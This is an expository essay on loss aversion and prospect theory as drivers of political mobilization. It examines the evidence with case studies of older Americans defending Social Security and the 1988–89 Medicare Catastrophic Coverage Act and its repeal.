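# Loss aversion and threat as drivers of political mobilization

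## Loss aversion, reference points and what would count as evidence

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built it into prospect theory, their 1979 model of risky choice, and economists have since used it to explain share prices, working hours and trade policy. To political scientists, it also looks like a ready explanation for why people often seem to fight harder to keep a benefit than to win a new one of equal value.

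Mobilization here means taking political action, such as voting, writing to officials, donating, joining or protesting, rather than merely holding an opinion. The simplest argument is that people dislike losing something about twice as much as they like gaining it, that a threatened cut is a loss, and that threatened cuts should therefore mobilize more people than proposed improvements do. But the "twice" estimate comes mostly from experiments with bets, and whether a cut counts as a loss depends on what people compare it with. People may also dislike a cut without being willing to give up an evening to speak against it at a public meeting.

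### The value function

In expected utility theory, the standard model that prospect theory challenged, people judge a choice by the total wealth it would leave them with. In prospect theory, they judge it by the change from a reference point, the level against which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. A value function gives each change a subjective value, and it flattens as the change grows, so the step from 0 to 100 dollars matters more than the step from 1,000 to 1,100. Loss aversion is the function's greater steepness for losses than for gains, which makes a loss matter more than a gain of the same size.

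Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, wrote the function in two parts, where x is the change from the reference point:

v(x) = x^α, if x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β, if x is a loss

The exponents α and β set how fast the curve flattens. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, sets how much a loss weighs relative to an equal gain. A person with λ above 1 is loss averse, while a person with λ below 1 is "loss tolerant" and gives gains more weight. To estimate these numbers, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose between gambles and sure sums on a computer, over three one-hour sessions. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. With those values, a gain of 100 dollars has a subjective value of 100^0.88, or about 58, and a loss of 100 dollars has a value of −2.25 times that, or about −130.

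The same students also answered some simpler questions about even-odds bets. To accept a bet that might lose them $100, the median student wanted a possible win of $202. Another pair of questions tested whether it mattered if the worst outcome was a loss or a gain. When a bet's possible loss grew from $20 to $50, the students wanted its possible win to grow by $62. The experimenters then added $70 to the known amounts, so that no outcome was a loss and the worst result fell from a $50 win to a $20 win. This time the students wanted the larger win to grow by only $29. The worst outcome dropped by $30 in both cases, but the students wanted about twice that amount in compensation when it was a loss and about the same amount when it was a gain.

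### Where the reference point sits

The reference point is fairly obvious in a laboratory bet but seldom obvious in politics. Suppose a pensioner receives 1,000 dollars a month, and the government promises to raise this to 1,100 and then withdraws the promise. The table uses the 1992 estimates to value the pensioner's possible outcomes, first relative to the old benefit and then relative to the promised one.

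| Monthly payment | Value measured from the old benefit (1,000) | Value measured from the promise (1,100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | +58 | 0 |
| 1,050 | +31 | −70 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −130 |
| 900 | −130 | −238 |

For a pensioner who compares the outcome with the old benefit, the withdrawn promise of a 100-dollar rise has a value of zero. It is a forgone gain, and forgone gains usually weigh less than losses of the same size. For a pensioner who compares it with the promised benefit, the withdrawal hurts as much as a 100-dollar cut would hurt someone who had never heard of the rise. If only half the promised rise is paid, the same 50 dollars is a modest gain to the first pensioner and a fair-sized loss to the second.

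Two accounts of the reference point dominate the literature. One puts it at the status quo, what people have now. The economists Lockwood and Rockey (2020), in *Negative Voters?*, adopt this for elections, arguing that people normally judge a reform's costs and benefits against existing policy. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2006) instead put it at what a person recently expected, including how likely they thought each outcome was. If the promised rise doesn't arrive, a pensioner who was sure of it feels the full −130. One who gave it an even chance compares the old benefit with both possible payments, giving each half the weight, and feels about −65, while one who never believed the promise feels no loss.

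Both accounts have some support in political data. Zhou, Ohtake and Tsutsui found that self-reported happiness around four US presidential elections responded both to a change in the party holding the presidency and to how the result compared with people's expectations. Losses seemed to weigh more than gains. People also adapted almost completely, as one would expect if the reference point shifts toward their current situation.

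A sense of fairness may supply another reference point. Lockwood and Rockey describe a model by Passarelli and Tabellini in which members of an interest group protest when policy leaves them with less than they think the group deserves. On that view, people can feel the loss of something they never had or expected to get.

With this many possible reference points, an analyst who chooses one after a protest can make almost any protest fit the theory. The analyst can choose the status quo if people rallied against a cut, or the promise if they rallied because a promised rise never came. Loss aversion predicts something only when independent evidence, such as a survey taken beforehand or a benefit people already receive, fixes the reference point before the analyst looks at who turned out.

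### How well the coefficient has held up

For decades researchers treated the loss aversion estimate of 2.25 as close to a constant, though it came from only 25 graduate students whose pay did not depend on their answers. The best-known attack was David Gal and Derek Rucker's *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018). *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) summarizes the critics' argument that much of the classic evidence has other explanations. Owners ask more for an object than non-owners will pay, and people stick with the arrangement they already have, but inertia would produce both results. Collins thinks the evidence from risky bets may be better, but even there he sees a conditional effect, which typically appears when the stakes are material and turning down the bet is not simply the status quo.

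Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 that loss aversion is real, though some conditions strengthen or weaken it. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) reran that work in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* and concluded that people are not loss averse when the losses are small. Both sides accept that circumstances matter, and much of the remaining dispute concerns small sums.

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave people in 19 countries the original prospect theory problems and reproduced most of the patterns. The results support the theory as a whole more strongly than they support loss aversion in particular because, as the researchers acknowledged, other parts of the theory could produce those choices.

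The broadest evidence on the loss aversion coefficient comes from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), which pools 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean is 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102, so the textbook figure was somewhat high but in the right region. The working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), reports that about 94 percent of the estimates exceed 1, but also that half of the studies recruited from universities and five in six used money as the reward. In its sample, three-quarters of the estimates set the reference point at zero, while 11.5 percent used the status quo and 3.4 percent an expectation. The average therefore describes how people, especially students, treat monetary bets with an obvious reference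 point, and is of little use for working out what a pensioner's reference point is.

Narrower reviews found less loss aversion. Walasek and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data behind 19 estimates from published experiments and got an average loss-aversion estimate of 1.31, with only six of the 19 showing statistically significant loss aversion. In separate experiments, Walasek and Stewart showed that the range of gains and losses on offer can produce the effect. Participants looked loss averse when gains ran up to $40 and losses only to $20, but the effect disappeared when gains and losses covered the same range.

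A more recent finding matters most for politics. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) measured loss aversion with real money in representative samples of about 3,000 people in the US. Across its surveys, about half of Americans were loss tolerant. One question offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses money on average, so a loss-averse person should reject it. Only 28 percent of a student sample accepted, but 60 percent of the public did. Economists asked to forecast the results were almost exactly right about the students but expected 30 percent of the public to accept. A general taste for gambling doesn't explain the result, because most of the public became cautious when a bet involved no possible loss.

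Political movements recruit from the public, not from university subject pools, so the findings of Chapman and colleagues undercut any easy inference from "people are loss averse" to "voters are loss averse". But the stakes in their study were small, and critics expect loss aversion to fade when stakes are small. A cut in a monthly pension, by contrast, is a material loss. It is probably reasonable to conclude that loss aversion over large, unwelcome changes is common, that its size outside the laboratory is uncertain, and that people differ a good deal.

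Individual differences in loss aversion are hard to measure. Gupta and Mukherjee (2025), in *Age-Related Differences in Loss Aversion*, pooled five datasets covering 1,120 people and found that loss aversion was lowest at around age 51 and higher among the young and the old. If this result holds, older voters have a small extra reason to resist cuts. *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches* applied four statistical methods to the choices of 686 participants. The methods produced similar estimates of the group median but significantly different estimates for individuals. That makes it difficult to classify voters as loss averse or loss tolerant and then check which of them protest.

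### Opinions, wording and action

People use "loss aversion" to refer to three different claims about politics. The opinion claim is that losses shape what people think of policies and politicians. The wording claim is that a message persuades better when it stresses what people may lose. The action claim is that a threatened loss makes people act. Evidence for one claim is often cited to support another.

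The first political work on loss aversion studied opinions. In *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, Quattrone and Tversky (1988) asked undergraduates how they would vote in hypothetical elections and referendums. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of study notes, illustrates the approach with a country whose economy is sluggish but still ahead of its neighbors'. The incumbent offers more of the same, and the challenger offers a risky program that might bring growth or decline. People tend to stay with the incumbent. If the country is behind its neighbors, the sluggish economy looks like a loss and the challenger's gamble becomes attractive. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that loss aversion favors incumbents in normal times and may favor challengers in bad ones. The study did not test whether respondents would vote or campaign.

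Alberto Alesina and Francesco Passarelli later built loss aversion into a formal model of a referendum on the size of a public project. The project brings each citizen benefits and costs, and, as Lockwood and Rockey explain, the citizen has to measure the two from separate reference points. If citizens first subtracted the costs from the benefits, the status quo would not affect their choice. With a loss-aversion coefficient of 2, losses count twice as much as equal gains, so a voter supports enlarging the project only if the extra benefit is more than twice the extra cost. A voter supports shrinking it only if the money saved is more than twice the benefit lost. Everyone else votes for the status quo.

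It follows that a modest shift in opinion does not change policy, that voters' preferred policies are closer together, and that a policy is hard to remove once adopted. Alesina and Passarelli give the reversal of opinion on Obamacare, the 2010 US health insurance law, as an example. Their model, however, assumes that every citizen votes, so it can explain which side people take in a referendum but not whether they turn out.

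Real elections fit the opinion claim reasonably well. Lockwood and Rockey found that in elections for US state governors, rising unemployment in a county was associated with a marked fall in the vote for the governor's party, while falling unemployment was associated with little or no gain. They also cite Danish survey data in which support for the government was about three times as sensitive to a worsening economy as to an improving one.

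The evidence for the wording claim is more mixed. A loss frame and a gain frame describe the same choice, one stressing possible losses and the other possible gains. In *Deciding on secession* (April 2025), Béchard, Bodet and colleagues gave 401 Quebec residents a choice between a certain and an uncertain future for their region. When the region was to stay in the federal state, a loss frame made people more willing to choose the uncertain option, as prospect theory predicts, but when it was to become independent, the gain frame had that effect. The paired options were deliberately not logically equivalent, since real political choices seldom are, so this was not a clean test of the theory, and the outcome was again a choice on a screen. The results still suggest that a loss frame has no fixed effect when the subject is a real political future.

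Explaining why people act is a separate problem, because one person's action is very unlikely to change the outcome. Suppose a cut would cost someone $1,000, and a letter to a senator has one chance in 100,000 of preventing it. Leaving aside the curvature of the value function, the letter is worth one cent to a person who weighs losses and gains equally. A loss aversion coefficient of 2.25 raises that to 2.25 cents, still much less than the price of a stamp. The person would also keep the benefit without writing if other people's letters saved it. Acting also takes time and money, and those losses are certain.

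Theorists who use loss aversion to explain participation have to add something that closes this gap. *A Theory of Political Participation* (Isa and Yucel, 2020) treats participation as insurance. Citizens who may have to pay a tax can protect themselves by participating, and loss-averse citizens will give up more for that protection. In the model, though, participating removes the threat with certainty, which a single vote or letter does not do. *The Behavioral Foundations of the Midterm Effect* (Patty, 2004) uses loss aversion to explain why the US president's party tends to do badly in midterm elections, mainly through who turns out. In one version of that theory, voters assume that their own vote decides the result and that the worst possible outcome follows if they stay at home. Loss aversion can then move people to vote, but mostly because of those beliefs.

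Such beliefs may be less strange than they sound. Quattrone and Tversky described a "voter's illusion", in which people treat their own decision as a sign of what others like them will do. Someone who thinks "if people like me stay home, we lose" believes one vote matters far more than the odds justify. Prospect theory doesn't clearly predict how people will weigh such small odds. People generally overweight small probabilities, but Tversky and Kahneman noted that they may give very small ones far too much weight or none at all.

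### Rival explanations

Loss aversion is only one possible reason people mobilize against a threat. The closest alternative is negativity bias, the tendency to attend and respond more to bad information than to good. Lockwood and Rockey attribute the asymmetry in the governors' results to loss aversion, but a voter with a secure job can punish a governor for other people's unemployment without having lost anything. If bystanders react to a threat as strongly as the people it would hurt, negativity bias is the better explanation.

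Status quo bias is a preference for the present arrangement simply because it is the present one. It can explain a "no" vote in a referendum, and it should lead people to resist even changes that would leave them better off. It has a weakness as an explanation of mobilization, at least where the bias is just inertia, because inertia keeps people at home.

The other two rival explanations have little to do with psychology. People who already receive a benefit know that they do and how much they get, whereas those who would gain from a new program often can't tell in advance that it would reach them. An existing benefit also tends to have organizations around it, with staff, mailing lists and members who have written to Congress before, while a proposed benefit has to start without them. People who weighed losses and gains equally, with a loss aversion coefficient of exactly 1, would still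 defend existing programs harder than they campaigned for new ones if the defenders knew their stake and had someone to organize them.

### The ideal test

A test could distinguish these explanations by presenting comparable people with either a gain or a loss of the same size and measuring how they respond. For example, researchers could randomly split several thousand pensioners into two groups. One group would learn of a bill to cut their monthly payments by $50, and the other of a bill to raise them by $50. Both bills would have the same odds of passing and come to a vote on the same day. The same organization would write to everyone, explain exactly how the bill would change their next check, and make the same request. The researchers would then count letters received, dollars given and seats filled at the hearing, rather than rely on what people say they would do.

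If the group facing the cut did more, neither organization nor knowledge of one's own stake could explain the gap, because the two groups would be equal in both. Negativity bias could still explain it, so another group could hear of the same cut for pensioners in another state, which would show how far bad news alone moves people. One more group could be promised the extra 50 dollars and then told they would not get it. They would lose nothing they had ever held, so any surge of letters from them would suggest that their reference point was what they expected to receive.

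Even a clean result would need careful interpretation, because a loss-aversion coefficient of 2 does not predict that a threatened loss will produce twice as many letters as an equal gain. People write when their urge to do so exceeds the trouble it takes, so the difference in letters depends on how many people are close to that threshold. A small difference in feeling could produce many more letters if writing takes a minute and many people are nearly willing, while a large difference might produce no more if writing requires a day's travel.

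No legislature will propose a loss for a random half of the population and an equal gain for the other half. Field experiments with advocacy groups' appeals can measure real action, but they vary only what people hear about a policy. In historical cases, people have stood to lose real money and have acted on it, but nobody offered a comparable group an equal gain at the same time, so the comparison has to come from a different year, program or group of people.

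## Older Americans and threats to Social Security

Social Security, the public pension program that Congress created in 1935, is the usual American example of a benefit that is politically risky to cut. It suits a test of loss aversion fairly well because recipients know how much they get each month and who pays it. Most of the evidence comes from the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell, whose 2003 book *How Policies Make Citizens* traced the program's effects on older people's politics. Much of her work explains how older people became able to defend the program rather than how strongly they dislike losing it.

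### From the least active age group to the most active

In the 1950s, older Americans took part in politics less than younger people did. Social Security then paid modest pensions to only a fraction of them. By the 1970s, it covered nearly everyone of retirement age and kept almost all recipients out of poverty, and its benefits rose automatically with prices. By the early 1980s, older people had overtaken younger people in voting, giving to campaigns and contacting officials, as Campbell recounts in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*.

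Campbell thinks the program itself did much of this. A pension gave people a steady income and let them retire, which gave them free time. It also gave them a stake in politics, since Congress now decided a large part of their income. And because a varied group of people now received the same benefit, parties and interest groups could address them together as "seniors". About half of American seniors belonged to the largest of those groups, AARP, around 2000. *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of the 2003 book, describes a loop in which the program gives older people the means to defend it against threats, and defending it preserves those means.

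Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, reports that people over 65 had more than 12 free hours a day, compared with five for people aged 35 to 49. The older group's average family income was about half as high, yet 12 percent of them gave money to a campaign in 1996, compared with 9 percent of the middle-aged and 3 percent of people under 35.

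A psychological trait that comes with age would not explain the change. Loss aversion may rise in old age, as Gupta and Mukherjee found, but it presumably did in the 1950s too, when older people were the least active group.

The historical record alone can't establish that Social Security caused the change, since older people's health and schooling improved over the same decades. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, a review of research on how policies shape later politics, acknowledges that causal inference remains a problem for the whole field. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* offers some support from an older program. It finds that Old Age Assistance, a means-tested benefit introduced in the 1930s, mobilized elderly Republicans who received it, and that President Franklin Roosevelt lost votes in Republican-leaning counties as a result. These recipients became more active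 after gaining a benefit, apparently without feeling much gratitude to the president who had signed it into law.

Like older Americans, families on welfare depended on the government, and in the 1990s Congress ended their legal entitlement to aid. Yet welfare recipients took part in politics even less than their low incomes and limited schooling would predict, so dislike of a loss does not seem to be enough to mobilize people. Campbell blames the program's design. Payments were small, and caseworkers asked probing questions and seemed to have great discretion over who got what. This left recipients with little money to spare for politics and little faith that officials would listen.

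### Dependence and letter writing

Richer people usually participate more in politics. In a 2002 study, Campbell examined whether Social Security was an exception, because poorer seniors rely on it far more. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of seniors got over 80 percent of their income from the program, the middle fifth 64 percent and the richest fifth 18 percent. A 10 percent cut in benefits would therefore have reduced a poor senior's income by about 8 percent and a rich senior's by less than 2 percent.

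Campbell used three surveys because none covered everything she needed. In the first, from 1981, 81 percent of seniors said they followed news about Social Security closely, compared with 54 percent of younger adults. No other age group followed any topic as closely, including income tax cuts and the wedding of Prince Charles and Lady Diana. However, the interviewers asked about "legislation to deal with changes in Social Security" in a year when the Reagan administration was trying to cut the program, so the 81 percent figure may overstate how closely seniors follow it in years without such a dispute.

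Interviewers for the 1990 Citizen Participation Study asked people in households receiving Social Security whether, in the past five years, they had complained to an official about their payments, considered a candidate's position on the program when voting, or given to a campaign partly out of concern about it. Complaints fell steeply as income rose, whereas political participation usually rises with income. Voting and giving with Social Security in mind first rose with income and then fell. Campbell had expected this because people vote for many reasons and the poorest have no money to give.

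Only 235 seniors answered these questions, and few had complained. Even among the poorest, the estimated probability of complaining was no more than about 6 percent, so the result for letters probably depends on about a dozen letter writers. The income terms in Campbell's model were statistically significant only when tested together. The model also held education constant. Better-educated seniors complained more, as is usual, and poorer seniors tend to have less schooling, so the unadjusted difference in letter writing between rich and poor seniors may have been smaller than the adjusted one.

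The wording of the question is also a problem, because a complaint about payments might concern a proposed cut, a missing check, or a pension that had always been too small. Campbell's study shows that people who depended more on the program were more active about it, but it doesn't show that a threat prompted their activity.

The income pattern does not fit loss aversion especially well either. Higher earners generally receive larger Social Security payments, so a 10 percent cut costs them more dollars. In prospect theory only the change matters, so richer pensioners should feel the larger loss. Expected utility theory explains the pattern more easily, because in that model an extra dollar matters more to someone with less money. By the same reasoning, poorer seniors should also be the most eager to write in support of a raise, but the 1990 questions could not test this.

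Recruitment may account for some of the activity. In the third survey, from 1996, political parties had contacted low-income seniors about as often as rich ones and middle-income seniors more often, whereas among younger adults they concentrated on the affluent. Poorer seniors also met at thousands of senior centers and subsidized meal programs, where they heard policy news and talked politics. Campbell cites a 1960s study in which 68 percent of members of old-age welfare clubs thought older people should organize to demand their rights, compared with 39 percent of similar nonmembers. People with those views may have been more likely to join, but the clubs still brought them together.

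### The surges of the 1980s

In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed to cut Social Security benefits for people who retired early and to delay a scheduled cost-of-living increase. The plan was a policy threat, a visible prospect that government will change policy in a way people do not want. Campbell describes surges of letters to Congress opposing this and later proposals. The administration soon dropped the 1981 plan.

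In work published in 2003, Campbell used surveys of individuals repeated over time to test whether threats prompted the letters. In the 1980s, seniors' letter writing surged when politicians threatened Social Security or Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. Reactions were strongest among the people each proposal would hurt most.

This is much better evidence about threat than the 2002 study provides. Seniors' schooling, free time and group identity do not change much from one season to the next, so they can't explain a sudden rise in letters, though they can explain why seniors were able to respond to the threat. Seniors with less at stake reacted less, which also counts against negativity bias as the sole explanation.

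It is less clear what the seniors of 1981 counted as a loss. The cut for early retirees would have affected people who had not yet claimed their pensions, and delaying the cost-of-living increase would not have reduced anyone's current check. Like the withdrawn promise of a raise, the delay was a loss only to people who compared their checks with something other than the old payment. If it provoked letters, the writers were probably comparing their checks with the increase they expected or with what their money used to buy. Once benefits were tied to prices, each future increase became something recipients could lose.

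Organizations and politicians also tried to spread alarm. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders About the Social Security System*, Reagan (1981) accused some members of Congress of maneuvers designed to "play on the fears of many Americans". A subcommittee of the Senate Finance Committee later held a hearing on "fright mail", alarming letters about Social Security that groups sent to older people, usually to ask for money. Such mail would tend to go out when a threat was in the news. A surge of letters to Congress could therefore reflect the threat, the appeals, or both, and surveys of who wrote cannot easily separate them.

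People can also respond to a loss that nobody has proposed. Bradley and Chen (2013), in *Participation without Representation*, report on a 2010 poll of 636 Americans aged 65 and over, taken after Congress passed Obamacare. In the poll, 42 percent believed the law would cut their basic Medicare benefits, and only 22 percent knew that it would not. The law reduced some payments to hospitals and private insurers, and its opponents described these reductions as cuts to Medicare.

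It is unclear whether the letters changed policy. Campbell's book says lawmakers heed seniors' surges of activity, but as Bradley and Chen point out, she found no evidence that letter writing affected how members of either party voted in Congress. Republicans' votes varied with the share of seniors in their districts, while Democrats' did not, largely because Democrats usually voted for seniors' interests anyway. The book's claim could still hold if letters work mostly by persuading leaders to abandon a proposal before it reaches a vote. But a plan can also collapse because it was badly prepared or unpopular with everyone, and Congress did agree to slower, less visible benefit cuts in 1983.

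The response also seems to have been specific to Social Security. Robert Binstock, a scholar of aging, told Harvard Magazine (*Making Things Happen*, 2003) that older people divide their votes among candidates in general elections much as younger people do. A senior could write to Congress to defend Social Security and then vote for either party.

### Did the prospect of a gain mobilize people too?

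To attribute the surges to loss aversion, one would want to know how older people reacted to a policy opportunity, a visible prospect that government will change policy in a way they want. The 1972 law that raised Social Security benefits by 20 percent would be a natural comparison, but the survey series Campbell used begins in 1973.

The best comparison is the expansion between 1950 and 1956, when Congress repeatedly raised benefits and brought some 30 million more Americans into the program. Yellin, in *Bringing the Constituents Back In*, read the mail in congressional files and found that ordinary people had pressed for the expansion in massive letter-writing campaigns. Scholars had previously credited it to experts inside the government. Many of the letter writers said they had never written to Congress before, and letters arrived faster when news spread that Congress was considering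 changes. One woman told a senator that it was up to her to "use up my precious evenings" writing to him. She accepted a small but certain loss of time for an improvement that might never come.

In the 1930s, when few older people had pensions, Francis Townsend proposed a monthly payment to every older retiree, and a national movement of clubs formed to support it. Older Americans thus organized for gains well before they had a large program to defend. Yellin argues that they became an active constituency earlier than scholars have assumed. This can be consistent with Campbell's finding that they took part less than the young in the 1950s, because a small proportion of a large group can send a large volume of mail.

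Yellin's evidence cannot settle whether threats mobilize more people than opportunities do. Letters kept in congressional files are not a sample of the population, so they can't be used to calculate a rate to compare with the surges of the 1980s. Many of the writers were also asking, at least partly, to recover a loss. Their most common complaint was that inflation had left benefits too low, and some listed their monthly expenses as proof. A raise to offset inflation would increase the dollar amount of their checks but only restore lost purchasing power.

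The same letters hint at other reference points. When an amendment to lower some women's retirement age failed, women immediately sent protests, although they had lost only a benefit they had hoped for. Doctors also flooded Congress with mail, but they wanted to stay out of Social Security, which they regarded as a step toward socialized medicine. The same legislation was a policy threat to doctors and an opportunity for others, and both groups wrote. Congress left most professions out of the program and raised benefits for the people already in it.

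A more recent gain was the prescription drug benefit that Congress added to Medicare in 2003. Kevin Donnellan, who directed AARP's grassroots work, told Harvard Magazine that year that people aged 50 to 64 had surprised him with how active they were, especially when AARP mobilized them on issues such as prescription drugs. Most people that age were not yet eligible for Medicare. Donnellan was describing his own organization's campaigns, but his remark suggests that a well-organized group can mobilize people around something they want.

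Campbell and a colleague compared seniors who enrolled in the new drug plans with those who did not, before and after the benefit took effect. They found no shift in support for Medicare spending or in views on the government's responsibility for health insurance. This is only weak evidence that gains matter less than losses. The study measured opinions, not action, and recipients got the benefit through private insurers, so many may not have connected it with the government. The law was also widely unpopular around the time it passed, though Bradley and Chen note that enrollment and satisfaction were later higher than expected.

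When Campbell reviewed the research in 2012, no movement of younger taxpayers against seniors' benefits had appeared, although commentators had long predicted one. Loss aversion would explain why pensioners fight harder than the taxpayers who might save money if Congress spent less on the old. The size of the stakes would also explain it, because a cut can take a large share of one pensioner's income while saving each of many workers a little. Younger people do respond to threats near them. Susan MacManus, a political scientist in Florida, told Harvard Magazine that they come to city council meetings if the city is planning something horrible in their neighborhood.

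### Private accounts and the disputes of 2025

In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed letting younger workers put part of their payroll taxes into private investment accounts. He promised nothing would change for people aged 55 or older. Older people still fought the plan, according to Campbell, and Congress never voted on it.

Seniors who believed the promise were not defending their own checks. They may have worried about their children's pensions or preferred the program as it was. Others probably doubted the promise. AARP also campaigned against the plan. The case therefore supports the view that Social Security has a constituency ready to defend it, but it is poor evidence that seniors opposed the plan to avoid a personal loss.

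The plan also had a financial weakness unrelated to protest. The political scientist Paul Pierson had described it years earlier, in work that Campbell's 2012 review summarizes. Today's payroll taxes pay for today's pensions, so if workers put their taxes into private accounts, the money for those pensions would have to come from somewhere else. In effect, one generation would pay for both current retirees' pensions and its own.

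Expectations may help explain why some younger people were more open to private accounts. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, told Harvard Magazine in 2003 that adults under 50 were more inclined toward them because they did not expect to enjoy Social Security as their elders had. This was her impression, but it fits Kőszegi and Rabin's account, in which people feel little loss in giving up what they never expected.

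The disputes of 2025 began over how the program was run. In February the Social Security Administration announced plans to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. In March it said that many people who could not verify their identity online would have to visit an office for tasks they had been able to do by phone. AARP objected, and Social Security became one of the causes at the nationwide "Hands Off" demonstrations in April. That month the agency dropped most of the phone restrictions but went ahead with the staff cuts.

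As in 1981, a threat was followed by an outcry and a retreat, but this sequence doesn't show how much effect the threat had. The demonstrators had many grievances against the Trump administration, and the agency may have had practical reasons to retreat, since closing a phone line sends more people to offices with fewer staff. Still, the contrast between the two decisions suggests that it matters whether people can trace a loss to its source. Someone who has to travel to an office instead of calling can identify the rule responsible, whereas staff cuts lead to longer waits, which could have several causes.

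The program's finances pose a much larger threat to payments. In 2025 its trustees projected that the retirement fund's reserves would run out in 2033, after which incoming revenue would cover about 77 percent of scheduled benefits. A pensioner due $1,000 a month would lose about $230. But this cut would happen if Congress did nothing, so pensioners who want to prevent it have to ask for a new law instead of opposing a bill.

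## The Medicare benefit that older voters had repealed in 1989

In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, the largest expansion of Medicare since the program began in 1965. Congress repealed it less than 17 months later, after protests by the older people it was supposed to help. Unlike the disputes over Social Security, this one involved both gains for some older people and losses of similar size for others.

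### What Congress offered and who was to pay

Medicare already covered most hospital and doctors' bills, but a long illness could still ruin a patient financially. Hospital patients paid part of the daily charge after 60 days, their 20 percent share of doctors' bills had no upper limit, and Medicare covered very few prescription drugs outside the hospital. *The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988*, a Congressional Budget Office paper (Christensen and Kasten, 1988), describes how the law would change this. From 1989, patients would pay one hospital deductible a year, initially $560, and nothing for further days. From 1990, their share of doctors' bills would stop at $1,370 a year. From 1991, Medicare would pay half the cost of prescription drugs above $600 a year, rising to 80 percent by 1993.

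President Reagan had insisted that the expansion not add to the deficit, so Medicare's enrollees had to pay for all of it. Almost all of them would pay an extra $4 a month in 1989, rising to $10.20 in 1993, which would cover a little over a third of the cost. The rest would come from a surtax on enrollees who owed income tax. In 1989 the surtax was 15 percent of a person's income tax bill, with a minimum of about $22 and a maximum of $800. By 1993 the rate would reach 28 percent and the maximum $1,050. Retirees could avoid the monthly premium by giving up Medicare's coverage of doctors' bills, but they could not avoid the surtax.

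The charges also started before most of the benefits, because Congress wanted to build up a reserve. In 1989, the new charges averaged about $12 a month per enrollee and the new benefits about $5. John Rother, AARP's policy director, told National Public Radio years later that charging first "may have been good economics, but it was terrible politics" (Rovner, 2003, *Comparison of New Medicare Bill to One in 1988*).

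### Winners and losers

Most enrollees stood to gain once all the benefits were in place. The economist Marilyn Moon (1990) wrote in *The Rise and Fall of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act* that people below the 70th percentile of income would pay less overall and people above it would pay more. Christensen and Kasten reached the same result by simulating the full law as if it had applied throughout 1988. The table gives their average annual changes per person, with savings as negative numbers.

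| Enrollees by income | Medical bills | Premiums and surtax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 10% | −$243 | −$139 | −$382 |
| 11–30% | −$160 | −$34 | −$194 |
| 31–50% | −$113 | +$23 | −$90 |
| 51–70% | −$112 | +$89 | −$22 |
| 71–90% | −$101 | +$302 | +$202 |
| Richest 10% | −$91 | +$522 | +$431 |

The poorest group's estimated premiums fell because Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, would pay more people's premiums. The estimates also assume that private insurers would lower their prices as Medicare took over some of their costs.

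The averages hide large differences between individuals. Suppose a widow who has no private insurance and owes no income tax spends 90 days in the hospital in 1989. Under the old rules, she would owe the $560 deductible plus $140 for each of the last 30 days, a total of $4,760. Under the Act, she would owe the $560 plus $48 in premiums, which is $4,152 less. If she stayed healthy, she would pay $48 for protection she did not use that year.

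Suppose a retired engineer owes $4,000 in income tax, and his former employer pays for a "Medigap" policy, private insurance that covers charges Medicare leaves to the patient. He would owe $600 in surtax and $48 in premiums. Under the old rules, his policy would have covered his full share of the same hospital stay, so in 1989 he would be $648 worse off whether or not he fell ill. About 62 percent of enrollees had Medigap insurance, and a former employer paid some or all of the premium for about a third of them.

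### From the signing to the repeal

Reagan signed the Act on July 1, 1988, with the support of AARP and majorities in both houses of Congress. *Catastrophic Politics*, Richard Himelfarb's 1995 history of the law, describes how that consensus seemed to set a precedent for expanding social insurance despite large deficits.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had attacked the bill before it passed. *Dealing with the Protests Over the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, by its analyst Edmund Haislmaier (1989), describes a flood of angry letters and phone calls and a rebellion within AARP. Heritage wanted Congress to abolish the surtax, so its account of older people's motives needs some caution. Its count of bill sponsors is more useful. By late August 1989, 260 of the 435 House members had sponsored at least one bill to repeal or change the law, including 115 who had voted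 for it the year before.

AARP's leaders had misjudged many of their members. Local chapters complained that the national office had barely consulted them, according to Charles Oliver's *In Whose Name?* (1989), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Rother later conceded that the law's supporters had been "too slow to react" to its critics (National Journal, *Remember 'Catastrophic'*, 2002).

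In July the House Ways and Means Committee narrowly approved a plan to halve the surtax and trim the benefits. The following month its chairman, Dan Rostenkowski, went to a senior center in Chicago to defend the law. Protesters confronted him, a woman climbed onto the hood of his car, and national television showed him fleeing down the street on foot. Jan Schakowsky, who helped organize the protest as director of a state seniors' group and later entered Congress, told National Journal that it made every member feel vulnerable. The protest may have had that effect, but by around that time a majority of the House had already sponsored or cosponsored bills to change the law.

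The Senate resisted repeal longer than the House. In September, members of its Finance Committee vowed to keep the program, and the Bush administration supported them because it wanted the program's early surplus to help reduce the deficit. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Backed by White House, Senators Vow Not to Repeal Catastrophic Care Program* that 19.2 million of the 33 million enrollees would owe no surtax and only 1.8 million would owe the maximum. The House nevertheless voted 360 to 66 for repeal. After the Senate failed to save a reduced version, Congress completed the repeal on November 22, 1989, keeping only a few provisions, most of which expanded Medicaid.

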